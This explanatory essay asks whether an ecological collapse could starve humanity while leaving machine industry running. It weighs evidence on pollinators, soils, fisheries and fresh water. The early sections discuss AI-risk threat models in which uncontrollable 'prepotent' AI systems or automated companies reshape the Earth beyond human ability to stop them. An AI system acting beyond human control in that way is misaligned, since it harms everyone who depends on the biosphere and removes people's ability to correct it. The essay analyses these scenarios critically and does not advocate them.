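# Human survival, machine industry and the biosphere: which needs living systems, and for what

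## The claim that ecological collapse would kill people and spare machines

People depend on working ecosystems for food and water, while mines, power plants and chip factories depend far less on living things. Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have concluded that an ecological disaster could starve humanity and still leave most of the world's machinery able to run. They usually mean a disaster caused by AI systems that people no longer control, or by rival systems whose conflict ruins the natural world as a side effect. If these writers are right, such systems would lose little from the damage and have no selfish reason to prevent it, but if they are wrong, the systems would be destroying their own supplies. Most of the evidence on the question comes from ecology, industry and energy rather than computer science.

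### A person and a chip factory, for one day

Space agencies have detailed figures for what a person consumes in a day, because they have to launch it. *Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions* (Ewert and Stromgren, 2019) gives daily figures for an 82 kg astronaut who exercises for 90 minutes a day: 0.89 kg of oxygen, 2.79 kg of drinking water and about 1.8 kg of food, excluding packaging and unopened packets. NASA (2023) plans for an average of 3,035 kilocalories a day. Much of the food's weight is water. A 1990 table of design values for a space station, reproduced in the National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support*, lists only 0.62 kg of dry food per person per day. Nearly all of that dry food was recently part of a plant or an animal.

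TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, used 5.78 billion kilowatt-hours of renewable electricity in 2025, according to its *2025 Climate and Nature Report*. That was 20.1% of its electricity, so the total was close to 29 billion. Spread over the 30 plants that the company assessed for climate risk, the total is about 2.6 million kilowatt-hours per plant per day, though this average is crude because offices use some of the power. The daily food of roughly three quarters of a million people contains the same amount of energy, but a chip plant doesn't need to get its energy from food. According to TCAN, a Taiwanese climate group, the power system behind the company's plants in Taiwan runs mainly on gas and coal, which are the remains of organisms that died long ago.

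TSMC has also listed what it and its suppliers depend on in nature: surface water and groundwater, steady water flow, clean water, a stable climate, protection from floods and storms, and fresh air with fairly little dust. The list does not include pollination, fertile soil, fish or timber. Their absence is only suggestive, because the company did the screening itself, using survey forms and interviews with consultants, and could easily have missed something several suppliers back. The real difference between the factory's needs and the astronaut's is food, since water matters as much to one as to the other. TSMC ranks drought as its most significant physical risk from climate change.

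Chip plants need food for their staff, even though the equipment needs none. In May 2025 auditors spent three days assessing water management at one of TSMC's chip-packaging plants. According to the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025), their tour included the wastewater plant, the chemical warehouse and the canteen.

### Terms

The *biosphere* is all living things on Earth together with the soils, waters and air they maintain. An *ecosystem service* is something useful that living systems supply, either a material, such as fish or timber, or a process, such as pollination or flood control.

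*Ecological collapse* is a loss of ecosystem function large enough to end an ecosystem's main services. The term could describe a worldwide harvest failure in a single dark year or a decline in pollinators over several decades, and people would have very different chances of coping with each. Anyone who uses the term therefore has to specify which services end and how fast.

*Machine industry* means the mines, power plants, refineries, factories, chip plants, data centres and transport that build and run machines. It is *self-sufficient* if it can maintain and reproduce itself without human labour, physical or mental. No industry today is close to being self-sufficient in this sense.

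The *asymmetry claim* is that an ecological collapse could starve humanity and leave machine industry substantially intact. The claim can be true even if some collapses would end differently and some factories would fail, but enough factories must survive, in the right combination, to keep making one another's spare parts.

### The Human Fragility Argument

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define the idea behind the asymmetry claim, which they call *prepotent* AI. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would change humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has changed it so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people then alive could stop or reverse the change, even if every one of them wanted to. The system need not be malicious or better than people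 at every intellectual task. One that copied itself and consumed resources too quickly for anyone to intervene would qualify. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which can destroy a large organism without being more intelligent than it.

The argument starts from the needs of the human body. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex and digestible food, air and water free of many poisons, and tolerable radiation, pressure and temperature. A large enough change in any one of these would be fatal. *Natural Resources and Population*, an encyclopedia article, lists only a constant supply of oxygen, drinkable water and digestible food for people in a mild climate. People can survive in a wider range of conditions than those set for healthy work. NASA keeps its crews between 18 and 27 °C, with oxygen pressure between 145 and 155 millimetres of mercury, but people in Siberia and the high Andes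 live far outside those limits.

Machines, by contrast, already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people need machines to keep them alive.

A prepotent AI changes the whole Earth and nobody can stop it. The early changes might not harm people, but many kinds of change would eventually break a condition for human life if they went on long enough, and losing any one condition would be enough to kill everyone. Critch and Krueger can therefore grant that any particular route to extinction is unlikely and still hold that extinction by some route is much likelier. As an invented example, suppose that there are seven conditions and that each independently has a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is then 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Real conditions would tend to fail together, since a change of climate affects food and water at once, and that would lower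 the chance that at least one fails.

They then compare an AI system to a planet. An arbitrarily generated planet would almost certainly be uninhabitable for humans, and they expect the same of the Earth after an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI is deployed. They conclude that humanity could not survive most potential future states of the Earth, so deploying such a system with no effort to make it safe would probably bring about one of those states. Coordinated effort would lower the risk, but it is hard to tell by how much without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity as a whole safe.

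The argument is weakest where it moves from "most states" to "probably". A count of possible states gives no probability without an assumption about how likely each state is. A random planet seems a poor model here, because the Earth starts out habitable and people built its machines to work on it as it is. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the danger depends on the distribution from which the AI would come and that human effort shapes that distribution, and they decline to put a number on the danger. They also cite research that points in opposite directions: Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems should be expected to fail catastrophically, and studies of organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. Their claim is conditional and applies to AI that nobody has tried to make safe.

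The part about accumulation also rests on an assumption. Changes to the Earth can accumulate only while whatever causes them keeps running. If factories could not operate without bees, an industry that poisoned the bees would shut itself down, perhaps while some people were still alive. "Prepotent" means that *people* cannot stop the process, but the process could still destroy something it needs to keep running. To rule that out, the argument needs something like the asymmetry claim to be true. Critch made the assumption explicit a year later in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where a web of automated companies uses up "resources critical to human survival but non-critical to machines".

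### Why a rover is not an industry

For machine industry to outlive the biosphere, mining, refining, power generation, manufacturing and repair would all have to continue in whatever conditions the collapse left behind. Single machines working in hostile places are almost no evidence that they could. A Mars rover shows that a finished machine can withstand Mars, but engineers on Earth designed it, miners dug the ore for its metals, factories made its chips and a ground crew plans its work. When a wheel fails, it stays broken. Satellites and robots on the sea floor depend on outside industry and support in the same way.

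Making a machine can also be more sensitive to the environment than running one. Chip factories, for example, must keep out dust that a rover can drive through. TSMC lists among its problems algal overgrowth in reservoirs, which adds to the load on its water treatment, and dust storms and haze, which add to the load on its cleanroom filters. This does not refute the asymmetry claim, because the factories already use electrically powered machinery to filter their air and purify their water, much as a spacecraft does for its crew.

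Spacecraft weaken the contrast between people and machines, because equipment can already provide most of what is on Critch and Krueger's list, though only for a handful of people and at great expense. According to Ewert and Stromgren, equipment on the International Space Station recovers about 99% of the water vapour that the crew's breath, sweat and washing put into the air, and around 85% of the water in their urine. It also makes oxygen by splitting water. On paper, such a system yields 5.33 kg of recycled water per person per day against a requirement of 5.03 kg. In practice, spacewalks, experiments and maintenance use up that margin, and the station still needs deliveries. Air and water are close to a closed loop, but Ewert and Stromgren call growing food in space "nascent". Because food is the exception, the asymmetry claim is better put in terms of hunger and thirst than of human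 fragility in general.

### Six premises

To hold, the asymmetry claim needs all of the following:

1. A large enough ecological collapse cuts off human food and water.
2. People could not replace that food and water in time.
3. Industry's own living inputs are few, and it can replace them.
4. The air, water and temperatures left behind still suit machines.
5. Robots can do the work that people do now.
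6. The cause of the collapse does not itself wreck industry.

If premise 1 or 2 is false, people survive. If any other premise is false, industry stops too, either immediately or when its spare parts run out.

Premise 5 is false today because people staff the mines, refineries and chip plants. If they all starved next year, the buildings would be intact but idle. The asymmetry claim is therefore about a future industry, unless "intact" means only that the equipment is undamaged. The scientist James Lovelock disagreed with premise 4, since he thought intelligent machines would need living things to keep the planet cool. Premise 6 is hard to reconcile with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's expectation that machines will ruin the biosphere with their waste heat, because too much heat is bad for machines as well.

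The premises need to be assessed one at a time because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the whole claim. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, for AI catastrophes in general, every step from an initial failure to extinction needs its own argument. Worldwide disruption does not entail the collapse of civilisation, and collapse does not entail extinction, because people live in many places, rely on infrastructure to very different degrees and can sometimes adapt. Something further has to eliminate the survivors. This makes premises 1 and 2 hard to establish. Even a famine that killed billions would not cause human extinction if some coastal villages survived by fishing.

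The asymmetry claim also differs in logic from the Human Fragility Argument. Every condition Critch and Krueger add strengthens their case, since failing any one is fatal, whereas every added premise weakens the asymmetry claim, since all of them have to hold. If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 26%. Those numbers are also invented, and someone who claims only that such a collapse is possible can accept a low figure. But even that claim requires a single event that satisfies all six premises, and a collapse violent enough to guarantee premise 1 may also make premise 6 false.

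Premise 2 is in tension with the premises about industry. If power plants and factories survive, with robots to run them, they could desalinate seawater for the survivors and perhaps manufacture some kind of food. People would then starve only if the food could not be made fast enough, or if whoever controls the factories did not make it. Writers on AI catastrophe generally have the second situation in mind. In that case, Premise 2 depends as much on who controls the factories as on food technology, and showing that industry *could* feed everyone would not refute it.

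### What it means to depend on living things

An operation's dependence on a living thing is *direct* when the operation itself uses it, as a bakery uses flour, and *indirect* when only a worker or supplier needs it. A copper mine depends indirectly on wheat: it uses none, but its miners eat bread, and digging stops if the wheat fails. A list of what the mine buys omits the miners' food, so it makes mining look less dependent on the biosphere than it is. But counting that food as a permanent need of mining overstates the dependence, since the need would disappear if robots replaced the miners. Food for workers therefore belongs under premise 5. A supplier's need for a plant-based chemical belongs under premise 3, since it would remain even if robots did all the work.

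How soon people would go hungry (premise 1) and how long industry could run on what it already has (premise 3) both depend on the difference between a *stock* and a *flow*. Coal and grain both hold energy that plants once captured from sunlight. Coal is a stock that built up over millions of years, and it would burn just as well if every plant on Earth died tomorrow. Grain is a flow that farmers have to grow again every year, and granaries do little more than bridge the gap between harvests. Premise 4 also depends on this difference, because the oxygen in the atmosphere is a stock for both furnaces and lungs. That is why premise 1 includes food and water but not air. A stock can be small, though. The backup tanks at each of TSMC's plants hold two days' water.

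Whether a living input is *replaceable* seldom has a yes-or-no answer. A substitute provides the same function by non-living means, and its usefulness depends on its cost, its scale and the time needed to build it. Desalinated seawater, for example, does not depend on rain. In 2025 TSMC signed agreements to buy a further 136,000 cubic metres of it a day, enough drinking water for nearly 49 million people at the astronaut's 2.79 kg a day each. An order that large from one company suggests that people near a coast with a working power supply are unlikely to die for lack of drinking water. Supplying water for crops is a much bigger problem, and supplying food is bigger still.

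The same test of replaceability must apply to premises 2 and 3. The comparison is fair only if people and factories get the same warning and can draw on the same electricity. If factories have thirty years to find a lubricant that does not come from plants, but people have a single season to find something else to eat, the result does not establish a fact about machines.

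## What people take from pollinators, soils, fisheries and fresh water

Premise 1 requires that an ecological collapse would cut off human food and water. That depends on which ecosystem services end, because calories and nutrients come from rather different parts of the living world. A few grasses and roots supply most of the calories, and a person without calories dies within weeks or months. Vitamins, minerals and good protein come from a much wider range of plants and animals, and a shortage of them usually does harm over years.

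### Pollinators

Most flowering plants set seed and fruit only after pollen reaches the female part of a flower. Wind carries the pollen of some species. Insects, especially bees, carry it for many others, and birds and bats do so in some places. A crop plant that gets too few visits from pollinators may bear less fruit, or none.

People who ask how much food depends on pollinators tend to hear the largest available figure. In Mongabay's news article *Pollinator declines linked to half million early human deaths annually* (2023), it is 75% of humanity's crops. The usual source is a 2007 review by the agroecologist Alexandra-Maria Klein and colleagues, who selected 124 crops representing the top 99% of global food production, according to *Pollinator Power*. The 75% is a share of the types of crop, not of the amount of food, so Brazil nuts count as much as soybeans. A crop also counts even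 if insects raise its yield only slightly.

Animal-pollinated crops supply only 35–40% of food crop production by volume, according to the review article *Ecosystem services and agriculture*, and most of that would still grow without animals. Aizen and colleagues (2009) estimated that a complete loss of pollinators would cut total agricultural production by 3–8%, using United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) data on 87 crops from 1961 to 2006.

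What separates 35% from 3–8% is each crop's *dependence ratio*, the fraction of its yield that disappears when pollinators do. Researchers can measure it by covering some flowers with mesh, leaving others open and comparing the harvests. The total loss is then a weighted sum:

lost output = sum over all crops of (share of total output × dependence ratio)

A crop that makes up 2% of output and has a ratio of 0.25 adds half a percentage point to the loss. If the crops that benefit from pollinators make up 35% of output and the total loss is 3–8%, those crops lose on average only about 9–23% of their yield. *The importance of multi‐year studies and commercial yield metrics*, a study of British raspberries, gives a similar total of 5–8% of human food by volume.

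A crop's tonnage is a poor guide to the calories it supplies. A tonne of melons feeds far fewer people than a tonne of wheat, while rapeseed and sunflower, which both gain from inspollinating insects, produce oil, the densest source of calories. *Effects of decreases of animal pollinators on human nutrition and global health* (Smith, Singh and colleagues, 2015) reports that 32 countries, including the United States and many European nations, get 5–10% of their dietary calories directly from the action of pollinators. If pollinators declined, farmers could try to make up the lost output by planting more land, but according to *Ecosystem services and agriculture*, the percentage increase in land would be much larger than the percentage loss in production, especially in developing countries.

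The loss is still small next to total food supply, because rice, maize and wheat have the highest production volumes in the world and none of them depends on animals for pollination, as *Spatial and Temporal Trends of Global Pollination Benefit* notes. Wind and gravity carry maize pollen from the tassel at the top of the plant to the silks on the ears below, while wheat and rice flowers mostly fertilise themselves. Potatoes, cassava and yams don't need pollinators either, because farmers plant pieces of tuber or stem and people eat a part of the plant that forms without pollination. Carrot roots and onion bulbs also grow without insects, but producing seed for later crops requires them, so a count based on one season's harvest misses some of the vegetables that would disappear afterwards.

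#### The modelled deaths

In 2015, Smith and colleagues tried to estimate how many people would die from the change in diet. They compiled data on the supply of 224 foods in 156 countries and reduced the supply of each crop according to its dependence ratio, taken from Klein's review. This gave the percentage fall in fruit, vegetables, nuts and seeds in each country. They applied these percentages to surveys of what people of each age and sex eat, then used established links between diet and disease to estimate the resulting deaths.

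In a model by Smith and colleagues, losing all pollinators cut the world's fruit supply by 22.9%, vegetables by 16.3%, and nuts and seeds by 22.1%, and raised yearly deaths by 1.42 million, or 2.7%. Losing half of all pollination raised them by 700,000. Nearly all the harm came from diseases such as heart disease, stroke, diabetes and some cancers. Lack of vitamins caused few of the deaths, although an extra 71 million people in poorer countries fell short of vitamin A and an extra 173 million fell short of folate. Another 2.2 billion people already get too little vitamin A and would get less. Smith and colleagues left any worsening of those people's health out of the death count, which is one reason they think the count is too low.

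The model cannot show whether anyone would starve, because Smith and colleagues held calories constant by replacing any lost from fruit or nuts with calories from cereals, roots and tubers. They call this assumption conservative, and add that a severe decline in pollinators could leave some regions short of calories later in the century. But they also assumed that nobody adapts by pollinating crops by hand, taking supplements or importing more of the missing foods, which makes the estimate too high. The uncertainty range, 1.38 to 1.48 million deaths, is narrow only because it covers uncertainty in the measured inputs but not in these two assumptions.

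A later study, *Pollinator Deficits, Food Consumption, and Consequences for Human Health* (Smith, Mueller and colleagues, 2022), estimated how much crop yield is already lost because there are too few pollinators. It covered 63 pollinator-dependent crops and divided the land that grows each one into 100 climate zones. In each zone, it treated the yield that only the best tenth of the land exceeds as attainable, and measured the gap between that and a country's actual yield. Field data from an earlier study of 33 farming systems suggested that poor pollination explains about a quarter of such gaps. As an invented example, if the attainable mango yield were 10 tonnes per hectare and a country's farms averaged 6, the gap would be 4 tonnes. Enough pollinators would close a quarter of that gap, adding 1 tonne per hectare and raising the harvest by about 17%.

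A trade model then estimated who would have eaten the extra food, and a health model estimated how many of them would have lived longer. By this estimate, the present shortage of pollinators reduces the world's fruit, vegetable and nut production by 3–5% and causes 427,000 deaths a year. The estimate of deaths ranges from 86,000 to 691,000. It starts from an uncertain "quarter", which could be anywhere from 5.5% to 45.4% according to the field data. One of the researchers told Mongabay that the number of deaths is "on the order of hundreds of thousands" a year, which seems about as precise as the method allows.

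The two studies' figures can't be compared directly. The 2022 figure is about 30% of the 2015 one, but the food loss behind it is only about a fifth as large, so the ratio does not mean that the world is 30% of the way to losing its pollinators. In the field data, a crop's dependence ratio unexpectedly did not help to predict its yield. The 2015 model depends entirely on those ratios. This result doesn't refute the model, since the fields had more or fewer insects rather than none, but it is a reason to treat the crop-by-crop numbers with caution.

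World averages also hide large differences between populations. Ellis, Myers and Ricketts (2015), in *Do Pollinators Contribute to Nutritional Health?*, used the actual diets of people in four developing countries and found that the share newly at risk of a deficiency without pollinators ranged from 0 to 56%, depending on the population and nutrient. The risk grew most for vitamin A, among people whose intake was already moderate. Pollinator loss also costs poor farmers money. Smith and colleagues calculated in 2022 that the value of crop production in Honduras, Nepal and Nigeria is already 12–31% lower than it would be with abundant pollinators. A family that sells fruit to buy grain can therefore go hungry when there are too few bees, even though grain doesn't depend on bees for pollination.

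#### What could replace them

Workers already pollinate vanilla and cacao by hand in some places, but these are particularly valuable crops. Doing the same for every squash and almond flower would take an enormous amount of labour. Commercial growers usually make up for a shortage of wild insects with hives of honeybees. But honeybees are living things too, subject to pests and food shortages, and the number of hives has not kept pace with the crops that rely on them. *Global agricultural productivity is threatened by increasing pollinator dependence* describes a steady rise in farming's reliance on pollinators since the late 1970s.

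Some of the nutrients are easier to replace. Factories make vitamin A and folic acid cheaply, and millers in many countries add them to flour. Adding them would prevent much of the blindness and many of the birth defects. It would probably not prevent most of the deaths in the 2015 model, which came from not eating enough fruit, vegetables and nuts. Those foods seem to protect the heart, but there is little evidence that vitamin tablets do.

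All these estimates cover only the loss of pollination. If insects disappeared, farms would also lose the predators of crop pests and many of the animals that break down dung and dead wood. Wild plants would suffer more than farms. According to *Trends in Pollination Scientists' Research*, a third of flowering plant species would produce no seeds without pollinators. Trees can live for decades without reproducing, so much of that damage would arrive slowly.

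### Soils

The cereals that would survive the loss of bees still need soil. Soil bacteria and fungi break down dead leaves, roots and dung, and release nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur in forms that plants can absorb. Some bacteria, many of them in the roots of beans and clover, turn nitrogen gas from the air into ammonia. Other fungi attach to roots and bring in phosphorus from beyond the roots' reach. Worms, roots and sticky microbial secretions bind mineral grains into crumbs, and the gaps between them let water soak in and air reach the roots.

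Nearly all human calories come from plants grown in soil or from animals that ate them. The main exceptions are fish and hydroponic vegetables, which together provide perhaps one or two per cent. More food therefore depends on soil than on any of the other three services. It is harder to determine how fast people could lose that soil.

#### The "60 harvests"

According to a popular slogan, the world has 60 harvests left before its soils run out. Other versions put the number at 100 or 30. Our World in Data's *Do we only have 60 harvests left?* (2021) traces the figure of 60 to a senior official at an FAO conference, with no known calculation behind it. The figure of 100 seems to come from a British study comparing soils in Leicester's allotments with those on nearby farms, but the paper does not appear to contain the number.

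Evans, Quinton and colleagues (2020), in *Soil lifespans and how they can be extended by land use*, replaced the slogan with measurements, from 255 sites and 10,030 plot years (one plot watched for one year is a plot year). The lifespan of a soil in this work is the time until its topsoil has gone, if it keeps thinning at the present rate. Topsoil is commonly about 30 cm deep, so the sum is:

lifespan in years = 30 cm ÷ net loss in cm per year

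A field that loses half a centimetre a year therefore has 60 years left. Measured rates of soil loss span five orders of magnitude, so the slogan does not hold for every field on Earth. Among conventionally farmed soils, 16% had a lifespan under 100 years, but more than 90% would last longer than 60. The median lifespan of soils that were thinning was 491 years. Of the conventional soils, 18% would last over 10,000 years and 7% were getting thicker.

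Soil management changes these figures a lot. Only 7% of soils under conservation methods had less than a century left, and about a fifth were thickening. Where farmers ploughed and planted up and down a slope, 37% of soils had less than a century left, compared with 7% where they worked across it. None of the plots with cover crops (plants that protect the ground between harvests) had less than a century left.

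These figures are shares of measured plots, which erosion researchers don't pick at random, so 16% of plots may not mean 16% of the world's farmland. A soil's lifespan is also a poor guide to harvests, which may decline long before the last of the topsoil washes off. Even so, the figures make a sudden worldwide famine from erosion very hard to believe. On plots that researchers had deliberately kept bare of plants, a fair stand-in for land where the vegetation has died, 34% of soils had lifespans of less than 100 years, and the other two thirds would keep some topsoil for longer than that.

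Erosion is thus a threat over generations, and people have long known how to slow it. Soils could fail within a few years only if something poisoned them, dried them out or killed the organisms in them. *How much ecological loss would starve humanity* covers the case in which the microbes or the plants themselves die.

#### Synthetic nitrogen

Of everything soil life supplies, industry has gone furthest in replacing nitrogen. Plants need it for protein. It makes up 78% of the air, but as a gas it is useless to them, because a very strong bond holds the two atoms of each molecule together. The Haber–Bosch process, which German chemists developed shortly before the First World War, breaks that bond without any bacteria. A plant passes nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst, usually at 400–500 °C and more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure, and they combine into ammonia:

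N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Nearly all synthetic nitrogen fertiliser is made from ammonia. Most of the hydrogen used to make ammonia comes from natural gas or coal, though an electric current can also split it from water.

The geographer Vaclav Smil estimated that about 40% of the people alive around the year 2000 depended on synthetic nitrogen fertiliser for their food, and later estimates come close to half. These estimates compare today's harvests with what the same farmland would produce using only the nitrogen from manure, legumes, rain and the soil's own reserves. They assume that diets stay roughly the same, so they don't directly predict how many people would die if the fertiliser plants closed. Livestock eat a large share of the world's grain, and people could eat more of it themselves or plant more beans. But those changes would take several seasons and a good deal of coordination, so a sudden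 stop would very likely cause famine.

People already depend on machine industry as well as living things for food. Industry depends much less on living things in this case. A fertiliser plant could run beside a dead field, since its inputs are air, fuel and water. But people can't eat the ammonia it makes. A living crop has to take it up first, and the crop needs other things that ammonia doesn't provide.

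Industry also supplies phosphorus and potassium, which it mines from deposits that built up long ago. Soil structure is harder for industry to replace. A field that has lost its organic matter holds less water between rains and forms a crust that seedlings struggle to break, and extra nitrogen fixes neither problem. Even urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, works mainly through soil life, because enzymes from microbes and plants must break it down into ammonia before roots can use most of it. Ammonium nitrate does not need that step.

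Some growers raise crops without soil. Commercial greenhouses grow lettuce and tomatoes in trays of water with dissolved nutrients, and experimenters have grown wheat this way. Lettuce has hardly any calories, though, and the world's cereals occupy around 700 million hectares. Moving any large part of that into tanks would be a larger construction project than anyone has attempted, and the food would still come from plants. *Whether industry could feed people without farms or wild nature* examines a different kind of substitute, making food from electricity without plants.

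### Fisheries

Unlike most major foods, wild fish grow without anyone planting or feeding them. Plankton grow on sunlight and dissolved nutrients, small animals eat the plankton, larger animals eat the small ones, and boats catch some of the fish. Fisheries scientists call each fished population a "stock". A stock keeps up its numbers if boats take no more than it replaces. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that 62.4% of stocks were sustainably fished by that test in FAO's latest assessment, a new low. Farming News' *FAO* (2026) reports that sustainable stocks supplied 72.6% of landings by weight, which implies that they yield larger catches on average than overfished ones.

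The world produced 195 million tonnes of aquatic animals in 2024, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026), the summary of its report on fisheries and fish farming. Wild catches made up about 92 million tonnes and have stayed between 86 and 94 million since the late 1980s. Nearly all the growth since then has come from farms, whose output passed 100 million tonnes for the first time.

Aquatic animals provide little of people's food energy. Supply in 2023 averaged 21.1 kg per person, or 58 grams a day, measured as whole animals. If each gram yields roughly 0.6 kilocalories after the bones, shells and guts are removed, they provide about 35 kilocalories a day, a little over 1% of what NASA plans for an astronaut. Their share of protein is larger, at 15% of the world's animal protein, as Chibuzor reported in *Generated by 230 Economic Territories, Global Fisheries, Aquaculture Production Trade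 Hits $184bn* (2026), and about 6% of all protein, according to FAO's previous edition.

The main value of aquatic foods in poor diets may be their vitamins, minerals and omega-3 fats. FAO's *Consumption of Aquatic Foods* lists vitamins A, B and D, iron, calcium, zinc, iodine and selenium among their nutrients, and calls them a primary dietary source of omega-3 fats. Many of these nutrients are scarce in a diet of plants, so even a small portion can help. A family that lives mainly on rice or cassava may get most of its iron and vitamin B12 from a handful of small dried fish, which adds few calories. Omega-3 fats matter for the growth of a baby's brain, and FAO cites evidence of slower development in children whose mothers ate little of them.

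#### Who would be hurt most

About 3.1 billion people get at least a fifth of their animal protein from aquatic animals. Countries that eat less fish per person can be more exposed to its loss. In 2019, people in high-income countries ate 26.5 kg each and those in low-income countries 5.4 kg, but fish made up 13% of animal protein in the richer group and 17% in the poorer one, because the gap in meat consumption was even wider. In Cambodia, Sierra Leone, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Ghana, Mozambique and some small island states, fish provided at least half of animal protein.

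In the newest data, Africa's fish supply of 9.1 kg per person is the lowest of any continent and less than half the world average, but fish provide about 19% of animal protein there and as much as 54% in some countries, according to Mayoyo (2026), in *Africa's growing demand for aquatic foods creates a supply gap*. About a third of the supply is imported, and much of that is cheap and rich in nutrients, so the loss of fish in a distant ocean could worsen African diets.

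If every fishery and fish farm stopped, the world would lose about 6% of its protein and just over 1% of its calories. This would not cause general famine, but particular countries would suffer severe malnutrition. They would also suffer hunger, because the sector supports more than 600 million livelihoods and people without wages can't buy other food. No current forecast comes near such a loss. Under high emissions, FAO expects the mass of fish available to catch to fall by more than 10% by 2050 in several regions, which is serious but gradual.

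#### Farmed fish and other replacements

Replacing wild catch with farmed fish would still leave people dependent on living systems. Farms already supply over 59% of aquatic animal food by FAO's count, which slightly overstates their share because it includes the shells of farmed oysters and prawns. Farmed carp and mussels can feed on plankton in the water around them, but salmon and prawns eat pellets that contain soya, grain and often ground-up wild fish. The supply of wild fish for feed can vary sharply. Catches of Peruvian anchoveta, the main fish that processors grind for feed, rose from 2.4 million tonnes in 2023 to over 5 million in 2024. Without wild fish, farms would have to rely more on crops, and therefore on soil.

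Chicken, eggs and beans can replace the protein from fish, but producing them also requires soil. The micronutrients are easier to replace. Many countries already add iodine to salt, factories can supply iron and zinc, and algae or bacteria grown in vats produce omega-3 fats and vitamin B12. The vats rely on only a few species and would keep working if ocean life collapsed. The remaining difficulty is getting these products to places like a fishing village in Sierra Leone, which is more a problem of money and roads than of biology.

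Fisheries matter in a different way for the question of extinction. At the same 0.6 kilocalories per gram, the wild catch contains enough energy to feed about 50 million people. That is less than 1% of the world's eight billion people, but it would be a large number of survivors if farms failed and the seas did not.

### Fresh water

Ecosystems contribute to drinking water mainly by storing and cleaning it. They don't make the fresh water itself. The sun evaporates it from the sea, leaving the salt behind, and it falls as rain whether or not there is a forest underneath, although forests influence how much falls and where.

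A wetland slows a stream so that mud and the germs clinging to it sink. Its plants take up nitrogen and phosphorus, and bacteria in the airless mud turn nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas. Forest roots hold hillsides in place and keep silt out of reservoirs. As rain seeps down towards an aquifer, soil microbes digest much of the organic matter it carries, and many germs die or stick to soil particles.

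New York City relies on protected land to keep its water clean. Most of its water comes from the Catskill and Delaware watersheds to the north-west, and regulators let the city deliver that water unfiltered so long as it protects the land. The city still disinfects the water, but it has avoided building a filtration plant that would cost billions of dollars. Other cities use treatment plants, where operators add a chemical that makes fine particles clump together, let the clumps settle, pass the water through sand and kill the remaining germs with chlorine, ozone or ultraviolet light. None of these steps needs living things, except in some filters where a film of microbes helps clean the water.

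When a wetland or forest disappears, a city with treatment works usually has dirtier raw water and higher treatment bills, but it still has tap water. Treatment has limits, however. In August 2014, toxin from a bloom of microbes in Lake Erie got into the supply of Toledo, Ohio, and officials told around 400,000 people not to drink the water for more than two days. Boiling the water would have concentrated the toxin. The city's treatment plant was working but had not dosed the water heavily enough for such a severe bloom, and adding more activated carbon solved the problem. Fertiliser running off farms had fed the bloom.

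Around two billion people still lack a safely managed supply of drinking water, and many of them take their water from wells, springs and rivers with little or no treatment. Those who use wells rely on the soil above to clean the water. If the soil stops doing so, they get cholera or dysentery unless they can boil the water or obtain chlorine, which factories make from salt and electricity and which costs a household very little.

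#### Water from the sea

The most common method of desalination, reverse osmosis, forces seawater through a membrane that lets water pass and holds back the salt. A modern plant uses roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre. At that rate, desalinating the 2.79 kg of water an astronaut drinks each day would take about 0.01 kilowatt-hours. The astronaut's daily food contains about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of energy, some 350 times as much. Desalinating 50 litres a day for each of eight billion people, enough for basic washing and cooking, would take under 2% of the electricity the world now generates. Pumping the water inland would take more electricity, considerably more in some places.

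Desalination plants around the world can produce about 100 million cubic metres of fresh water a day, which would come to 12 litres for every person alive if it were shared equally. Many of the plants are around the Persian Gulf, where some cities have hardly any other source. These cities are the best evidence that large populations can drink without a river or a wetland, though they import most of their food.

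Crops need far more water than people drink. Growing a kilogram of wheat takes around 1,500 litres, from rain or irrigation. Desalinating that much would use a little over 5 kilowatt-hours, which is more than the food energy in the wheat, about 4 kilowatt-hours. Farmers in a few dry countries do irrigate with desalinated water, mostly for vegetables and fruit that sell for a high price. Replacing the rain on the world's grain fields would be much harder, and a collapse that disrupted rainfall would threaten people's food supply long before they ran out of drinking water.

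Premise 2 looks false for drinking water wherever treatment or desalination plants keep running. Many people could still fall ill or die during the change, as the Toledo case and the two billion people without safe supplies show, and no one could build the missing plants in a week.

### The four services compared

The table ranks the services by what would happen if each one stopped while the others carried on. Rank 1 marks the largest loss in the calorie and nutrient columns, and the easiest replacement in the last column. "Fresh water" here means the natural cleaning and storage of drinking water, not the rain that crops need. The order in the last column is partly a judgement. Fisheries rank ahead of pollinators there because other foods can replace fish, while squash flowers still have to be pollinated to produce squash. Substitutes for fish also depend on soil, so fisheries would rank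 as harder to replace if soils failed too.

| Service | Calories lost | Nutrients lost | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soils | 1: nearly all, since cereals, roots and livestock feed grow in soil | 1: most of them, along with the crops | 4: factories supply nitrogen, but nothing yet replaces soil for growing cereals at scale |
| Pollinators | 2: roughly 3–8% of crop output by volume, and 5–10% of calories in some countries | 2: about a fifth of the world's fruit, nuts and seeds, and a sixth of its vegetables | 3: hand pollination for a few valuable crops; supplements for some vitamins |
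| Fisheries | 3: about 1% | 3: 15% of animal protein, and half or more in the most exposed countries; iodine, iron and omega-3 fats | 2: other protein and supplements, if people can afford them |
| Fresh water | 4: none directly | 4: very few | 1: treatment works and desalination already serve whole cities |

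## How much ecological loss would starve humanity

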